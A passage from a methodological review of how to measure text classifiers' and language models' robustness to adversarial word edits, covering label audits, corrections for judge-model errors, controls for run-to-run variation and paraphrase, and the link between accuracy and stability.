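- The original label is still correct for the changed text.
- A separate detector does not recognize the changed text as an attack.

On the entailment task, three of the attacks changed the correct label of about 40% of texts, averaged across the models. The rate was higher for BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model, and lower for DeepWordBug. On the news task, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%. Swapping a word can easily break the logical relation between two sentences, but a sports story usually has many other words that identify it as sport.

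The revised success rates were far lower than the usual ones. Against one model, GPT-2 XL, TextFooler's rate on the entailment task fell from 94.9% to 6%. If TextFooler changed 40% of the labels for this model too, the label check accounts for at most 40 points of that drop, and the detector must account for at least the remaining 49 or so. The detector was especially good at detecting this attack because Gupta and colleagues had trained it on TextFooler's output. It also detected 40–84% of the entailment attacks from other methods, apart from BAE.

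The detector is relevant to whether an attack would get through a defended system, but not to whether the classifier's answer was wrong. A robustness test should therefore report the label check and the detector's results separately.

One of the researchers also labelled a sample of the changed texts by hand and marked those that had no valid label:

| Task and attack | No valid label | GPT-4 agreed with the person on the rest |
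|---|---|---|
| Entailment, TextFooler | 35% | 80.0% |
| Entailment, DeepWordBug | 17% | 84.3% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 12% | 98.9% |
| News topics, DeepWordBug | 4% | 95.8% |

Over a third of TextFooler's entailment texts were either incomprehensible or fell between two labels, so an audit needs a "no clear label" option. Without one, a reader or a model has to guess, and each guess is recorded in the results as an unchanged or changed label.

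### Checks in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies check or preserve the original label with human audits, language-model judges and rules that protect certain words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports one of the worst audit results. Human evaluators found that only 7% of BeamAttack's changed texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had a different meaning and 30% made no sense. The attack deleted some words and filled gaps with words that a language model predicted from context, including antonyms. Nearly all the audited texts came from attacks on one model trained to resist them, which may have required more drastic changes than usual.

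Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, present an attack that guides its search with a weighted sum of scores for similarity, number of changes, grammar and fluency, so better fluency can offset lower similarity. In their evaluation, a language model rated the finished texts as preserving meaning better than those from earlier attacks.

Tran reports scores for whole families of perturbations. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, compared 313 pairs of original and changed texts and judged whether each pair had the same meaning:

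| Perturbations | Share judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|
| Formatting, such as extra spaces or line breaks | 100% |
| Equivalent forms, such as curly for straight quotation marks | 100% |
| Padding before and after the text | 100% |
| Word-level changes, such as typos and synonyms | 74% |
| Average of all perturbations meant to preserve meaning | 67% |
| Average of perturbations meant to change the content | 15% |

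The judge clearly separated the last two groups, but the scores come from only six original texts, and Tran says that they are not a validated ranking. No person checked the judge's verdicts. The judge gave low scores to character-level changes, such as replacing letters with similar-looking digits, although Tran notes that a reader can still recover the meaning. But it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". For a classification test, the judge would also have to assess whether the original label still applies, since a text can change its meaning and keep its label.

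One of Tran's perturbations deletes common words such as "the" but keeps question words, negations and logical words. This rule prevents an obvious kind of label change, since deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" would reverse the sentiment. But a list of protected words can't cover every word that carries the label, which may be an ordinary adjective, as in "the acting is amateurish".

### Correcting the count from an audited sample

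Suppose a search attack turns 400 of 1,000 correct answers into wrong ones, a success rate of 40%. People read a random 100 of those 400 changed texts and find that the original label still applies to 80. An estimated 320 of the 400 are therefore genuine failures, which lowers the estimated success rate to 32%. The 95% Wilson interval for 80 out of 100 is 71% to 87%, which puts the success rate between 28.4% and 34.7%.

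This rate applies to the texts that the attack happened to produce. The search stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed, so it did not check for label-preserving versions of the other 80 texts. If all 80 had such a version, a more careful attack could still reach 40%.

With a fixed perturbation, the tester should also audit texts on which the classifier's answer stayed the same, because some of those answers may no longer be correct. Suppose the perturbation leaves 800 of 1,000 correct answers unchanged and turns 200 wrong, and people read 100 texts from each group:

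| Result by the original label | Texts | Label still applies in the audit | Estimated texts with the same label | Estimated texts with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 200 | 75 of 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Right both times | 800 | 97 of 100 | 776 | 24 |

The perturbation preserved the label of about 926 texts, and the classifier failed on 150 of them, a failure rate of 16.2% instead of the original 20%. If there are only two labels, the classifier's changed answers were correct for the 50 texts in the top row, and its unchanged answers were wrong for the 24 in the bottom row. A tester who audited only the apparent failures would have missed those 24 errors.

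### How a judge's errors widen the uncertainty

A language model can check all 400 texts from the search attack in minutes, but it will get some of them wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses four quantities:

- θ is the share of texts whose label really survived.
- *p* is the share whose label survived according to the judge.
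- *q*₁ is the share of surviving labels that the judge correctly recognizes.
- *q*₀ is the share of changed labels that the judge correctly recognizes.

The judge's "survived" verdicts include correct ones and mistakes, so *p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

To estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, the tester needs texts that people have also labelled. Suppose people labelled 100 similar texts in an earlier test. The judge correctly classified 51 of the 60 surviving labels, so *q*₁ = 0.85, and 32 of the 40 changed ones, so *q*₀ = 0.80. In the current test, it marks the label as surviving in 288 of the 400 texts, so *p* = 0.72. The corrected share is (0.72 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.80, or 320 texts. The judge's own count would undercount genuine failures by 32.

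The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because *q*₁ and *q*₀ are themselves estimates. With *n* texts for the judge to check, and *m*₁ surviving and *m*₀ changed labels in the human sample, the approximate 95% interval is

θ ± 1.96 √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The divisor at the end measures how informative the judge is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. When it is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The effect is large even in this example:

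| Judge | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Judge's own share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% | 80% | 76% to 84% |
| Good | 0.85 | 0.80 | 72% | 80% | 66% to 94% |
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.60 | 64% | 80% | 44% to 100% |

Even the good judge gives a wider interval than the 71% to 87% from having people read 100 of the 400 texts. If people can read a sample from the attack being tested, the tester should use their answers directly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers PPI++, which can then add the judge's verdicts on the remaining texts. In this example, that would narrow the interval by about an eighth.

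The older correction is more useful when one human sample must cover many attacks or models, but this works only if the judge has the same error rate on all of them. Tran's low scores for character-level changes suggest that the error rate may vary, so each type of perturbation should have its own human sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to divide that sample between surviving and changed labels to get the shortest interval.

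The same formula gives a rough check on Gupta and colleagues' results. If GPT-4 was wrong 10–20% of the time, equally often whether or not the label had really changed, then the share of entailment labels that changed drops from an apparent 40% to 33–38%, which still supports the finding.

### What would settle a disputed case

For most tasks, the best evidence of whether the original label still applies is how people label the changed text. They should follow the same instructions as the original labelers, without seeing the original text or either of the classifier's answers. If "riveting" was changed to "baffling", for example, someone who has just read the original may read "baffling" more kindly than someone who has not. Several people should label each text, with "no clear label" as an option.

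| What most readers choose for the changed text | What the right-to-wrong change was |
|---|---|
| The original label | A robustness failure |
| The classifier's new label | A correct response to a different text |
| Some other label | An error, but the perturbation did not preserve the label |
| No clear label, or no majority | Not a valid test, so the tester leaves it out and reports how many there were |

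A separate group of readers should label the original text in the same way. If both the original and the changed version split their readers three to two, the change probably didn't make the text ambiguous. The original label was already doubtful, and the classifier may have matched it by luck before the change.

Readers' opinions are not enough to settle whether a changed text keeps its label when the label depends on something outside the text. An email is phishing because its sender wants to steal something, and a misspelling does not change that. The question is then whether the altered email could still work, for instance whether its link still leads to the fake login page and the recipient could understand what to do.

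For other tasks, even a perfect synonym can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label, so evidence about the label has to come from someone who knows how English was used in each period.

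## Whether the change to the text caused the change in the answer

The edit may not have caused the classifier's wrong answer, even when readers agree that the original label still applies to the changed text. Many text classifiers are now language models prompted to choose a label, and these can answer the same text differently on two runs. Suppose a model labels a certain review correctly in 80% of runs. If a tester runs it twice on the unchanged review, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the first answer is right and the second wrong. A tester who had added a typo before the second run would have attributed the error to the typo, even if the typo had no effect.

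A changed answer can have any of these causes:

- **Random variation.** The answer might have changed even if the text had stayed the same. A repeat baseline measures this: it is how often the answer changes when the same unchanged input is simply run again.
- **General sensitivity to wording.** Almost any edit of that size might have changed the answer. A paraphrase control, which rewords the text without changing its meaning, measures this together with random variation.
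- **The specific change.** A typo, say, may change more answers than other edits of the same size do.

The controls a tester needs depend on the claim. To show that typos make a classifier's answers less reliable, the tester only has to show that typos change its answers more often than repeat runs on the same text do. To show that typos do more harm than other edits, or that a model treats men and women differently, the tester also needs a paraphrase control.

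### Why the same text can get two answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at any temperature above zero, the model draws the next token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. At zero, it should always choose the most probable one.

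A model's answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, because computers round the results of their calculations. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many texts the computer processes in a batch. These tiny differences can change the answer only when two options are almost tied.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured how often a small language model's next-token choices changed when the input stayed the same. The experimenters ran each token sequence twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The second solo run changed none of the 32,640 choices. Batching changed 62 (0.19%), all at steps where the top two tokens' scores were less than 0.05 apart. A repeat baseline therefore has to use the same conditions as the real test. If a tester runs the originals alone and the changed texts in batches,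 repeating the originals alone will not reveal the variation that batching adds.

A small difference can grow if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, since one different token affects everything after it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to sort film reviews by sentiment and text messages into spam or legitimate. When the classifiers read the activations at the end of the input, a different batch size or number format changed 0.076% of verdicts. After the model had generated 20 tokens, that rose to 2.76%. Nearly all of the increase came from cases where the two runs had generated different text. In those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the generated tokens matched.

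At fixed settings, changes in wording usually affect results much more than random variation does. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeated the same tasks on three hosted models, and only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the items ever changed outcome. When they reworded the prompts without changing the meaning, the typical variation was 11 to 58 times as large as when they repeated the same prompts. At higher temperatures, random variation can make up a much larger share of the total.

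### A patient's gender and a plain paraphrase

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how a paraphrase control can overturn an apparent finding of gender bias. They swapped all the gendered words in 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

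A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers when the gender in the text was changed, compared with 6.0% when the text was paraphrased (p = 0.04). The extra effect of gender was only 1.4 percentage points, but it would have seemed much larger without the paraphrase for comparison.

The paraphrase has to change the text about as much as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answer questions about 100 patients, using paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens. When the question was whether the patient could manage at home, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases got heavier. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase would therefore exaggerate the effect of the edit, and a heavy paraphrase would hide the effect of a light edit.

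To match each control paraphrase to its edit, Yang and colleagues calculated the share of tokens that the edit changed in the text. They then asked another language model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the original while changing the same share, to within half a percentage point. If none of up to 50 attempts was close enough, they used the nearest one that did not exceed the target. In one patient's message, swapping the gender changed a single token, so the control also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

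They applied this control to MedPerturb, an earlier study that had reported that changes of gender and writing style affected medical decisions by language models more than those by human experts. The reanalysis covered four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care, two Llama models and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant after a correction for the number of tests. All five involved adding colourful language, such as "really" and exclamations, to the messages the smaller model read. On the question about managing at home, the rate of changed answers was 17 percentage points higher with this edit than with the matched paraphrase. Neither swapping nor removing the patient's gender had a significant effect.

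For the gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases were within the matching tolerance. For edits that rewrote much of the message, the paraphrases often changed the text too little. This makes the non-significant results more convincing, because even these smaller changes altered the answer about as often as the edits did. The five significant results, however, may be somewhat inflated.

With only 100 patients, the tests could have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have altered the meaning slightly, which would make an effect of the gender edit harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a non-significant result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing", which is a weaker claim than saying gender has no effect.

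The control can still detect some effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped each patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer changed for 87% of patients with the smaller model and 96% with the larger one, far more than under a paraphrase.

They also found a real bias in a classification task. Two Qwen3 models read 4,472 short biographies and classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the models' odds for "professor" by about 40%, but the models were usually so confident that the label seldom changed. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the label only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's extra label changes were no longer significant, but the shift in its probabilities was still significant. A tester who saves the probabilities can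 therefore detect effects that can't be detected from the labels alone.

On the MedPerturb data, comparing edits with repeat runs leads to different conclusions than comparing them with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues also ran each original and edited message ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeat runs of the same text would produce. Only two of those 14 also showed significantly more change than a paraphrase produced. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference, but the results suggest that most of these effects came from general sensitivity to wording.

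For a robustness test, that sensitivity is itself a fault, regardless of how the model handles gender. The paraphrase control shows that the problem is broader than the tester set out to study, so making the model ignore gender would probably not fix it.

The size of the problem depends on the model and the task. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) graded changes to multiple-choice questions from 0 (should not affect the reasoning) to 3 (clearly supports a different answer). They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and changes graded 0 often altered more than 20% of the answers. A 20% flip rate after a typo may therefore be normal for models like these.

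### How repeated tries create failures

Because a search attack tries many versions of each text, some of its successes can come from repetition alone. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a text wrongly each time, whatever the wording. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An attack whose edits had no effect would therefore have a success rate of 40%. With 100 tries per text, even a 0.1% chance of success per try gives a success rate of about 10%.

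The calculation assumes that every text has the same chance of a wrong answer. If 10% of the texts have a 50% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 5% per try, but ten tries produce a failure on only about 10% of the texts. Random variation tends to be concentrated on answers near a decision boundary, so a tester should measure the effect of repeated tries instead of calculating it from an average.

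*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes a control of this kind for an attack on models that solve mathematics problems. In the attack, one language model rewrites a problem up to 15 times, and another checks that the meaning is the same and that the target model's answer is wrong. Human reviewers checked 120 of the successful rewrites and found 117 valid. For the control, Hou and colleagues ran the target model on the original problem as many times as the attack had run the model, and counted a failure if any answer was wrong. They also ran each successful rewrite five more times to see whether the failure would recur.

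| Model and problem set | Failed when the original was repeated | Failed under attack | Right answers when failures were re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% | 46.5% |

The attack caused more failures than repetition in every case, but repetition alone caused many. Each model had initially solved all of its problems, yet the smaller model got 68% of the GSM8K problems wrong at least once when given them again unchanged.

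The first two columns are not quite comparable because the models answered the repeated originals at a temperature of 0.6 and the attack's rewrites at zero. At zero, repeating the originals would have produced far fewer failures. Random variation therefore probably explains less of the attack's success than the table suggests.

General sensitivity to wording may explain more of the failures. Hou and colleagues also tested the models on GSM-Plus, an existing set of altered GSM8K problems that was not tailored to them. With the same number of attempts and the same temperature of 0.6, the smaller model failed on 96.7% of the problems and the larger one on 84.0%, both higher than under the attack. GSM-Plus contains harder changes than paraphrases, so it is not a paraphrase control, but the result shows that failure rates can be high without a search for each model's particular weaknesses.

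An attack stops at the first wrong answer, which may be bad luck, so fresh runs give a fairer estimate of how often the model fails. In the re-tests, the models solved 41% to 54% of the rewrites that had counted as failures. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the weaknesses are reproducible, and a model that had solved the original every time would have become much less reliable. But they don't report five fresh runs of each original problem. If a model solved an original in only 60% of its runs, a rate of 54% on the rewrite would be almost no change.

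### What McNemar's test detects

With a fixed perturbation, testers often apply McNemar's test to the results before and after the change. The test dates from 1947, and uses only the texts whose result changed. With *b* right-to-wrong and *c* wrong-to-right changes, the statistic, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives it, is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a typo is added to each of 1,000 texts, and 60 answers go from right to wrong while 50 go from wrong to right. The statistic is 10²/110 = 0.91, with a p-value of about 0.34. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time. The test therefore gives no good evidence that the typo lowered accuracy, even though 110 answers, or 11%, changed between right and wrong.

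Other results for 1,000 texts show what the p-value depends on:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Texts that changed | Fall in accuracy | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 11% | 1 point | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 85 | 25 | 11% | 6 points | 32.7 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 0 | 1% | 1 point | 10.0 | 0.002 |

The classifier in the last row is by far the most stable, but its result is significant because every change went in the same direction. McNemar's test detects a net change in one direction, so a high p-value is not evidence of stability.

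The same thing happens in real tests. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about breast X-rays, then shuffled the answer options and added extra ones. On breast density, one model went from right to wrong on 813 images and from wrong to right on 763. The difference was not significant, although the result changed on more than a quarter of the images. In another test, rewording the question changed a different model's result on only 61 images, but 60 of those went from right to wrong, so the difference was significant.

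An exact version of the test is safer when few texts are changed. It treats each change as a fair coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The exact test ignores the other 11, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one is about 0.04.

Looking only at the net direction of the changes helps a tester account for random variation, which should move about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right when the same texts are run twice. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's test for this reason to check whether a change that makes a model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate. Answers often change even when nobody has altered the model, so changed answers alone do not show that it got worse. In a robustness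 test, a significant result is likewise evidence that random variation is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the specific edit was responsible, since a paraphrase might have lowered accuracy just as much.

The test does not suit a search attack that skips existing errors, because *c* is then zero by design. Six successes and no changes the other way give an exact p-value of 0.03, however many texts the attack failed on. The attack on 200 film reviews in TextAttack's documentation had 128 successes, so its p-value would be practically zero, but this would show only that the attack sometimes worked.

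Repeat runs have the same problem if the tester repeats only the texts that the model got right. The model's accuracy on those texts starts at 100%, so it can fall but not rise, even though the texts are unchanged.

### A design that separates the causes

For a fixed perturbation, a tester can run three versions of every text: the original, a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens, and the perturbed text. Each version needs several runs, say ten, at the same settings. The tester should mix the runs of all three versions so that a busy server or an update to a hosted model does not affect one version more than the others.

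For each version of each text, the tester then calculates the share of right answers. Suppose the averages are 86% for the originals, 82% for the paraphrases and 77% for the texts with typos. Typos lowered accuracy by 9 points, and a paraphrase of the same size would account for 4 of those. The tester can put an interval around the remaining 5 points with a bootstrap that resamples whole texts and keeps the three versions of each together, as Yang and colleagues did for their flip rates. The tester should also report the average change per text, corrected for variation between repeat runs, like the instability score in *The Illusion of Robustness*.

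Ten runs per text are enough to estimate an average over many texts, but often too few to show that an edit changed the model's answers on a single text. If a model gets a text right in nine of ten runs before an edit and four of ten after it, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06. With hundreds of texts, a few gaps of that size would appear by chance.

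A search attack needs a control with the same number of tries. Suppose a model labels 400 texts correctly on its first run, and the attack may try up to ten versions of each. The tester also runs the model ten more times on each original text, and once on each of ten different paraphrases of it. In all three cases, a text counts as a failure if any answer is wrong.

| What the model receives, up to ten times per text | Texts with at least one wrong answer |
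|---|---|
| The original text | 48 of 400 (12%) |
| Matched paraphrases | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Versions chosen by the attack | 180 of 400 (45%) |

In this invented example, random variation could account for about 12 of the 45 percentage points, and general sensitivity to wording for another 18. The attack's choice of edits added the remaining 15. The split is approximate, because a text can be vulnerable for more than one reason.

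The controls must get all ten tries, even on texts where the attack succeeded sooner. If the control got only three tries because the attack found a wrong answer on its third, the control would have less chance of finding a wrong answer on the texts where the attack succeeded quickly.

McNemar's test is useful here for comparing the attack with the paraphrases, rather than the answers before and after the attack. Suppose 90 texts failed only under the attack and 30 failed only under the paraphrases. A text could have failed under either one alone, and the statistic is (90 − 30)²/(90 + 30) = 30, so the higher number of failures under the attack is very unlikely to be due to chance.

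Finally, the tester should take each changed text that the model got wrong and run it and its original several more times. If the model is nearly always right on the original and nearly always wrong on the changed text, the failure is repeatable. If it is right about half the time on both, its answer was already unstable before the change.

### When deterministic classifiers need less

A classifier such as BERT or a small LSTM usually scores each label and picks the highest, with no random draw. If it runs on the tester's own computer with fixed settings, the same text should get the same label every time. To check this, the tester only needs to repeat the whole test set once, running the originals in the same batch sizes as the changed texts. If no labels change, the tester can skip the repeated runs and attribute each changed answer to the edit.

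The number format can affect whether labels change when the text does not. When Khatri used 32-bit numbers and varied only the batch size, none of 201,960 verdicts changed. The classifiers were small, took the internal numbers of language models as input, and ran on a few types of graphics processor, so testers with other equipment should still run the check. If a few labels do change, the tester can list those texts and leave them out of the right-to-wrong count.

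Repeated tries are less of a problem when the classifier is deterministic. It gives the same answer to the original text every time, so a search attack can succeed only by changing the text. But the classifier can still be sensitive to wording in general. A tester still needs a control with edits of the same size and the same number of tries before claiming that typos do more damage than other edits, or that an attack finds better edits than random choice would.

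## Whether robustness can be separated from accuracy

A tester who knows a classifier's accuracy might not need to measure its robustness separately. Suppose every classifier with 97% accuracy gave the same answer on about 90% of texts after a small change, and every classifier with 80% accuracy did so on about 70%. Accuracy would then predict the result of the robustness test, and developers could make a classifier more stable by making it more accurate. Splitting errors into natural and boundary error doesn't rule this out, because two quantities with separate definitions can still rise and fall together.

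### Accuracy as a predictor of consistency

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become stable on a task as they master it. They tested nine open-weight language models on six datasets ranging from IMDB film reviews to graduate-level science questions. They drew 100 texts from each dataset and gave each model every text in 24 configurations. These combined two wordings of the instructions, two or four worked examples, two temperatures and three levels of noise: none, a different character in place of each space, or a random string at the beginning and end.

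A text counted as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy went with 1.05 extra points of consistency. On the film reviews, the models were 95–97% accurate and 81–94% consistent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared these results with a random baseline, which assumes the 24 answers are independent and each is correct at the model's average rate. Under this assumption, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 right with probability 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. On the film reviews, the baseline was 33–54%, far below the measured consistencies. They conclude that researchers may not need to focus as much on robustness, since it should improve as models master more tasks.

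This baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes errors fall on texts at random. A model that gets the same three reviews out of 100 wrong every time has 97% accuracy and 100% consistency. Any model whose errors concentrate on difficult texts will beat the baseline, whether or not it handles changes well.

The correlation also depends mostly on differences between datasets. In the accuracies Ashury-Tahan and colleagues publish, about 87% of the variance is between datasets and 13% is between models on the same dataset. The 92.4% therefore mainly reflects models being more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science. A tester choosing a classifier for one task needs to know how models differ on that task. On the film reviews, the most consistent model changed its answer at least once on 6 of the 100 texts and the least consistent on 19, although their accuracies were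 within two points.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.91, in an existing benchmark of questions about tables. But on one of its datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness score. The benchmark scores robustness by how little a model's result on each question varies, so a model that nearly always fails scores well. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that consistent failure is not necessarily robustness.

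### How accuracy limits the number of flips

Some of the link between accuracy and stability is arithmetic. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) works out how much in a study of 41 open-weight models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model answered every question once per rotation of its options, so that every option appeared once in each position. A question flipped if the model's choice changed in content, not just in letter, between rotations. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy.

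Suppose there are *N* questions with *K* options each, and the model's average accuracy over all rotations is *A*. The model gives *NK* answers, of which *NK*(1 − *A*) are wrong. Only one option is correct, so a question that flips must get at least one wrong answer. The number of flipping questions therefore can't exceed the number of wrong answers, and dividing both by *N* gives

flip rate ≤ *K*(1 − *A*)

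The flip rate also can't exceed 100%. With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. At 75% accuracy or less, the formula allows every question to flip.

The same limit applies whenever a tester gives a classifier *K* versions of each text with the same correct label. With one original and one changed version, the two error rates must add up to at least the share of predictions that flip, which is the rule behind invariance tests. With Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' 24 configurations, the limit takes effect only at accuracies above 95.8%, so it can explain little of their correlation.

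To test whether the cap explained their own correlation, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by its cap. They then shuffled the ratios among combinations with the same number of options, multiplied them by the caps and recalculated the correlation. Shuffling breaks any real link between accuracy and stability but keeps the effect of the cap.

| Questions | Observed correlation | Typical correlation from the cap alone |
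|---|---|---|
| Two options | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Four options, accuracy above 75% | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Four options, accuracy of 75% or less | −0.88 | 0.00 |
| Ten options | −0.98 | 0.00 |

The cap is enough to produce the correlation in the first two rows, but it can't explain the other two. The correlation was also −0.94 when Ok and colleagues measured accuracy on different questions from those used for the flip rate, so models that are less accurate on a task do change their answers more often.

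The first row matters most for text classification, where two labels and high accuracy are common. With two labels, a text that flips has one right and one wrong answer, while a text that is wrong both times has two wrong answers. In the letters of the two-by-two table, the flip rate divided by its cap is

(*b* + *c*) / (*b* + *c* + 2*d*)

In Ok and colleagues' two-option results, accuracy had no clear correlation with the share of all wrong answers, before and after the change, that came from texts whose result changed (0.15, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.35). Accuracy limited the number of flips but did not predict how the errors divided between unstable answers and stable mistakes.

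A single accuracy figure can't distinguish a classifier whose labels flip when texts are changed from one that gets the same texts wrong both times. Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 texts before and after a change, and each gives 100 wrong answers out of 2,000, an average accuracy of 95%. One might have 100 texts that flip and none that are wrong both times, while the other might have no flips and 50 texts that are wrong both times.

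Ok and colleagues also show that a developer can increase stability by much more than accuracy. They had models answer each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and combined the probabilities. On questions with at least three options, this lowered the flip rate by about 15 percentage points but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points. The share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer every time rose by 6.2 points.

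### Similar accuracy with different stability

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the accuracies of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. But the larger model was consistent on 78% of the texts and the smaller one on 56%. The paper's regression would predict a difference in consistency of about one point.

Both models answered the same 100 questions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to sampling. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.01 no matter how the inconsistent texts overlap. Some of the gap may still be random variation between runs, because every configuration used a temperature above zero and the smaller model may vary more. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the same two models differed by six points in accuracy and 40 in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept that such differences exist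 but consider them modest compared with the overall trend.

A very weak model may also be highly consistent. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question from six benchmarks. Four of the weakest models had the same accuracy as one another on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, as they would if all four always chose the same option number. The paraphrases left the options in their original order, so such a model would be perfectly consistent while getting about three-quarters of the questions wrong.

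Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) make the clearest argument for the other side of the dispute in *Brittlebench*, where they call robustness "a distinct axis of model behavior" that average performance does not reveal. They applied typos, extra spaces, added punctuation, paraphrases and other perturbations to common benchmarks. A single perturbation changed the accuracy ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

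That figure counts any change in the order, even two neighbours swapping places, which would leave a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings. But the average correlation was only 0.63 to 0.67 when Romanou and colleagues put quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt without giving worked examples. They ran each test once, so random variation may account for some of the smaller changes.

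Lunardi and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings stayed fairly stable, and *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU after vocabulary changes. These results are compatible with Brittlebench's. Lunardi and colleagues' models had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, and a loss of a few points rarely reorders models that far apart. It can easily reorder six models that start with similar accuracies, and testers most need a measure besides accuracy when comparing models that close.

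Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the perturbations. Suppose a model answers 80% of all versions of all questions correctly. The perturbations account for none of the variation if it gets the same 80% of questions right in every version, and for all of it if it gets every question right in 80% of its versions. The share was around half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits because each version was run only once, so random variation counts as an effect of the perturbation.

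Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy, but perturbations still lowered that accuracy by 2.38 percentage points, compared with 2.79 without the reasoning. If stability simply followed accuracy, the reasoning should also have made the model much more stable.

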